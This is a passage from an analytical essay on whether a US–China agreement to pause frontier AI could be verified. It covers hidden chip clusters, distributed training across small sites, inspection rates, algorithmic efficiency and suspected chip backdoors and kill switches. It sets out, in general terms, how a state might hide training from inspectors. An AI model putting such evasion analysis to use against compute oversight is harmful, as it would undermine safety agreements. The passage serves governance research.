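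Even if nobody found the cluster, the model would take two years to produce and might be obsolete by then if other countries were still improving theirs. The 20,000 chips could also run far fewer copies of it than a normal frontier company's data centres could, which would limit its economic and military use.

The danger grows quickly with the number of chips. A comment on the AI Futures Project's article *Additional research for Plan A* quotes the project's estimate that China could secretly divert 0.1 to 1.4 percent of the world's AI computing power before a deal if it started a year ahead. The central estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s, which could finish the same training run in about ten days. That much computing power would need 1.4 to 2.4 gigawatts of electricity, depending on the chips' efficiency, so China would have to hide dozens of sites as big as Parshall's. The AI Futures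 Project says its team members had different intuitions about secret projects and remain quite uncertain.

Gan estimates how quickly a rival could catch up if it secretly restarted its whole AI programme. In his example, a country six months behind would overtake a paused leader after twelve months. If it waited until two years into the pause, it would need only 5.7 months, because both countries would have kept adding chips. Inspections that were fast enough at first could therefore become too slow later. Gan's numbers come from a scenario, not from measurements of China's programme, but any agreement that let chip stocks grow would face this problem, whatever the exact timing.

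### Smaller sites and cheaper training

A cheat could also divide the chips among many small sites. Each site would train its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchange updates with the others, so ordinary internet connections might be enough. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, assumes that each site has no more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, the most that Scher and colleagues' treaty would leave unregistered. Training a model with 10²⁵ operations, ten times the treaty's ceiling, would then take 34 sites and about $31 million in hardware. Reaching 10²⁶ would take 4,706 sites and $3.8 billion, because coordinating so many small sites wastes much of their computing power.

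Parshall's estimates are lower. He assumes connections ten times as fast and a state willing to add extra memory to its chips. He then calculates how many random inspections a year would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one site within two years, if every site had 16 chips and was inside a larger American business:

| Size of training run | Hidden sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
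| 10²⁵ operations | 13 | 24,112 |
| 10²⁶ operations | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ operations | 1,313 | 267 |

Larger projects are easier to find, because a single discovery can expose the whole project. Parshall considers these numbers manageable, since American workplace safety officials carry out about 30,000 inspections a year, but those officials are inspecting their own country. Catching a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about eleven times as many visits in one country as international chemical weapons inspectors made to industrial sites worldwide in 2017. Parshall also assumes that inspectors always recognize a hidden site when they visit it. Rahman warns that even if they found one, they might be unable to prove that it belonged to a larger training run.

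Utilities already find hidden equipment of about this size. Parshall describes how BC Hydro, a Canadian power company, looked for illegal cannabis growers by comparing the electricity entering each part of its network with the amount its customers' meters recorded. Each grower used about as much power as 16 AI chips with cooling. The method cut electricity theft by more than 80 percent, and it worked because the company wanted to find the growers.

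There is also little evidence so far that a state could train a frontier model this way. According to *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful decentralised training run had reached only about 0.1 percent of frontier scale. Rahman's model extrapolates from much smaller experiments. But Google and others are working to improve the technique, so a larger run may succeed while a treaty is still in force.

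Hidden chips can do more as algorithms improve. If the computing power needed for a given ability fell by a factor of three every year, as Scher and colleagues estimate, fewer than 10,000 chips could do the work of Parshall's 20,000 after eight months. After two years, about 2,200 would be enough, and satellites would probably miss them. Rahman assumes that a treaty restricting research would slow this fall to a factor of 1.5 a year. The number of chips needed would then halve in about 21 months instead of eight.

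Governments would have to check the research ban too, and an algorithm is much easier to hide than a data centre. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) acknowledges that publishing ways to detect forbidden research could help people hide it.

Baker and colleagues accept that inspectors probably cannot keep a given AI ability out of reach forever, but they think verification could allow time to understand dangerous new abilities and build defences before they spread. Limits on chip production could extend that time, at a high cost to the economy. Verification is therefore better suited to a pause of a few years than to one of several decades, unless governments also control research and the supply of chips.

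### Military secrets and suspected backdoors

Inspection can make a country less safe if it shows a rival what to copy or attack. The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, whose work Gan discusses, think this is why arms control is rare. Gan's model omits this problem and includes only the money spent on monitoring. The problem would be especially serious in China, where civilian and military AI suppliers overlap. American AI companies do military work too, and their models would be valuable to any inspector who could steal them.

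Baker and colleagues propose building small computer centres that both sides would guard. Inspectors would control the chips that ran the tests, while the country under inspection would control what left the building. The inspectors might receive only a pass or a fail. This would protect a model's parameters better than letting foreigners examine them directly. It would not hide the location of a military data centre, although the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were.

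Each side would also have to trust the equipment. On 31 July 2025, about two weeks after Washington agreed to allow sales of Nvidia's H20 chip again, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned the company to explain alleged backdoors in the chip, or hidden ways for an outsider to spy on or control it. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for location tracking in exported chips, and said American experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology as mature. It published no technical evidence. Nvidia denied that its chips contained backdoors, kill switches or spyware.

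The Chinese government had a commercial reason to make the accusation, because suspicion of Nvidia helps Huawei. But American politicians were asking for tracking, and four of the eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include kill switches. A Chinese official could reasonably worry that a chip that can prove compliance with a treaty could also let Washington turn off a Chinese data centre in a crisis. Americans would have the same worry about inspection devices made by Huawei.

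Separate devices would reduce this problem because neither country would have to trust the other's AI chips. Baker and colleagues want both sides to use the same simple, published designs, watch the devices being made and take apart a random sample. The owner of a data centre could keep the devices off the internet so they could not send out secrets or receive a command to shut down. If the two sides did want a shutdown system, it could require approval from several parties.

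These answers are plausible, but engineers still have to build the devices and test them against attack before either government could rely on them. The H20 dispute is weak evidence about whether Beijing would accept such devices, because Beijing was objecting to tracking that only Washington would control, with no matching check on American chips.

### Would Beijing accept the checks?

Even if engineers solved every technical problem, there could still be no agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten deliberately leave out legal, commercial and sovereignty disputes, but say these could make verification unworkable before technical problems do. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, expect severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in weapons, but think research and policy changes now could make other agreements cheaper and less threatening to security.

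Chinese experts disagree about verification. The Fudan University researchers thought companies could easily hide their training. On the evidence here, that is true of a site with a hundred chips but not of an undisguised site with 20,000. The Chinese scientists who signed the Venice and Shanghai statements were more hopeful, as was Zhou Bowen when he proposed mutual recognition of test results.

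None of these experts said whether American inspectors could enter a Chinese data centre or attach a device there, so we can infer little from their views about whether Beijing would accept the most intrusive checks.

The two governments could begin with less intrusive checks. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) describes video walkthroughs to confirm that exported chips are where the buyer said they would be, with an auditor telling staff where to point the camera. The paper suggests using export controls to test methods that a later AI agreement might need. The practice would be useful, but after the H20 dispute, Beijing might see any method first used to enforce American controls as a tool of containment. It would have less reason to object if Chinese auditors could also direct the camera in an American data centre, but Trump has rejected joint rules with China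 and might refuse.
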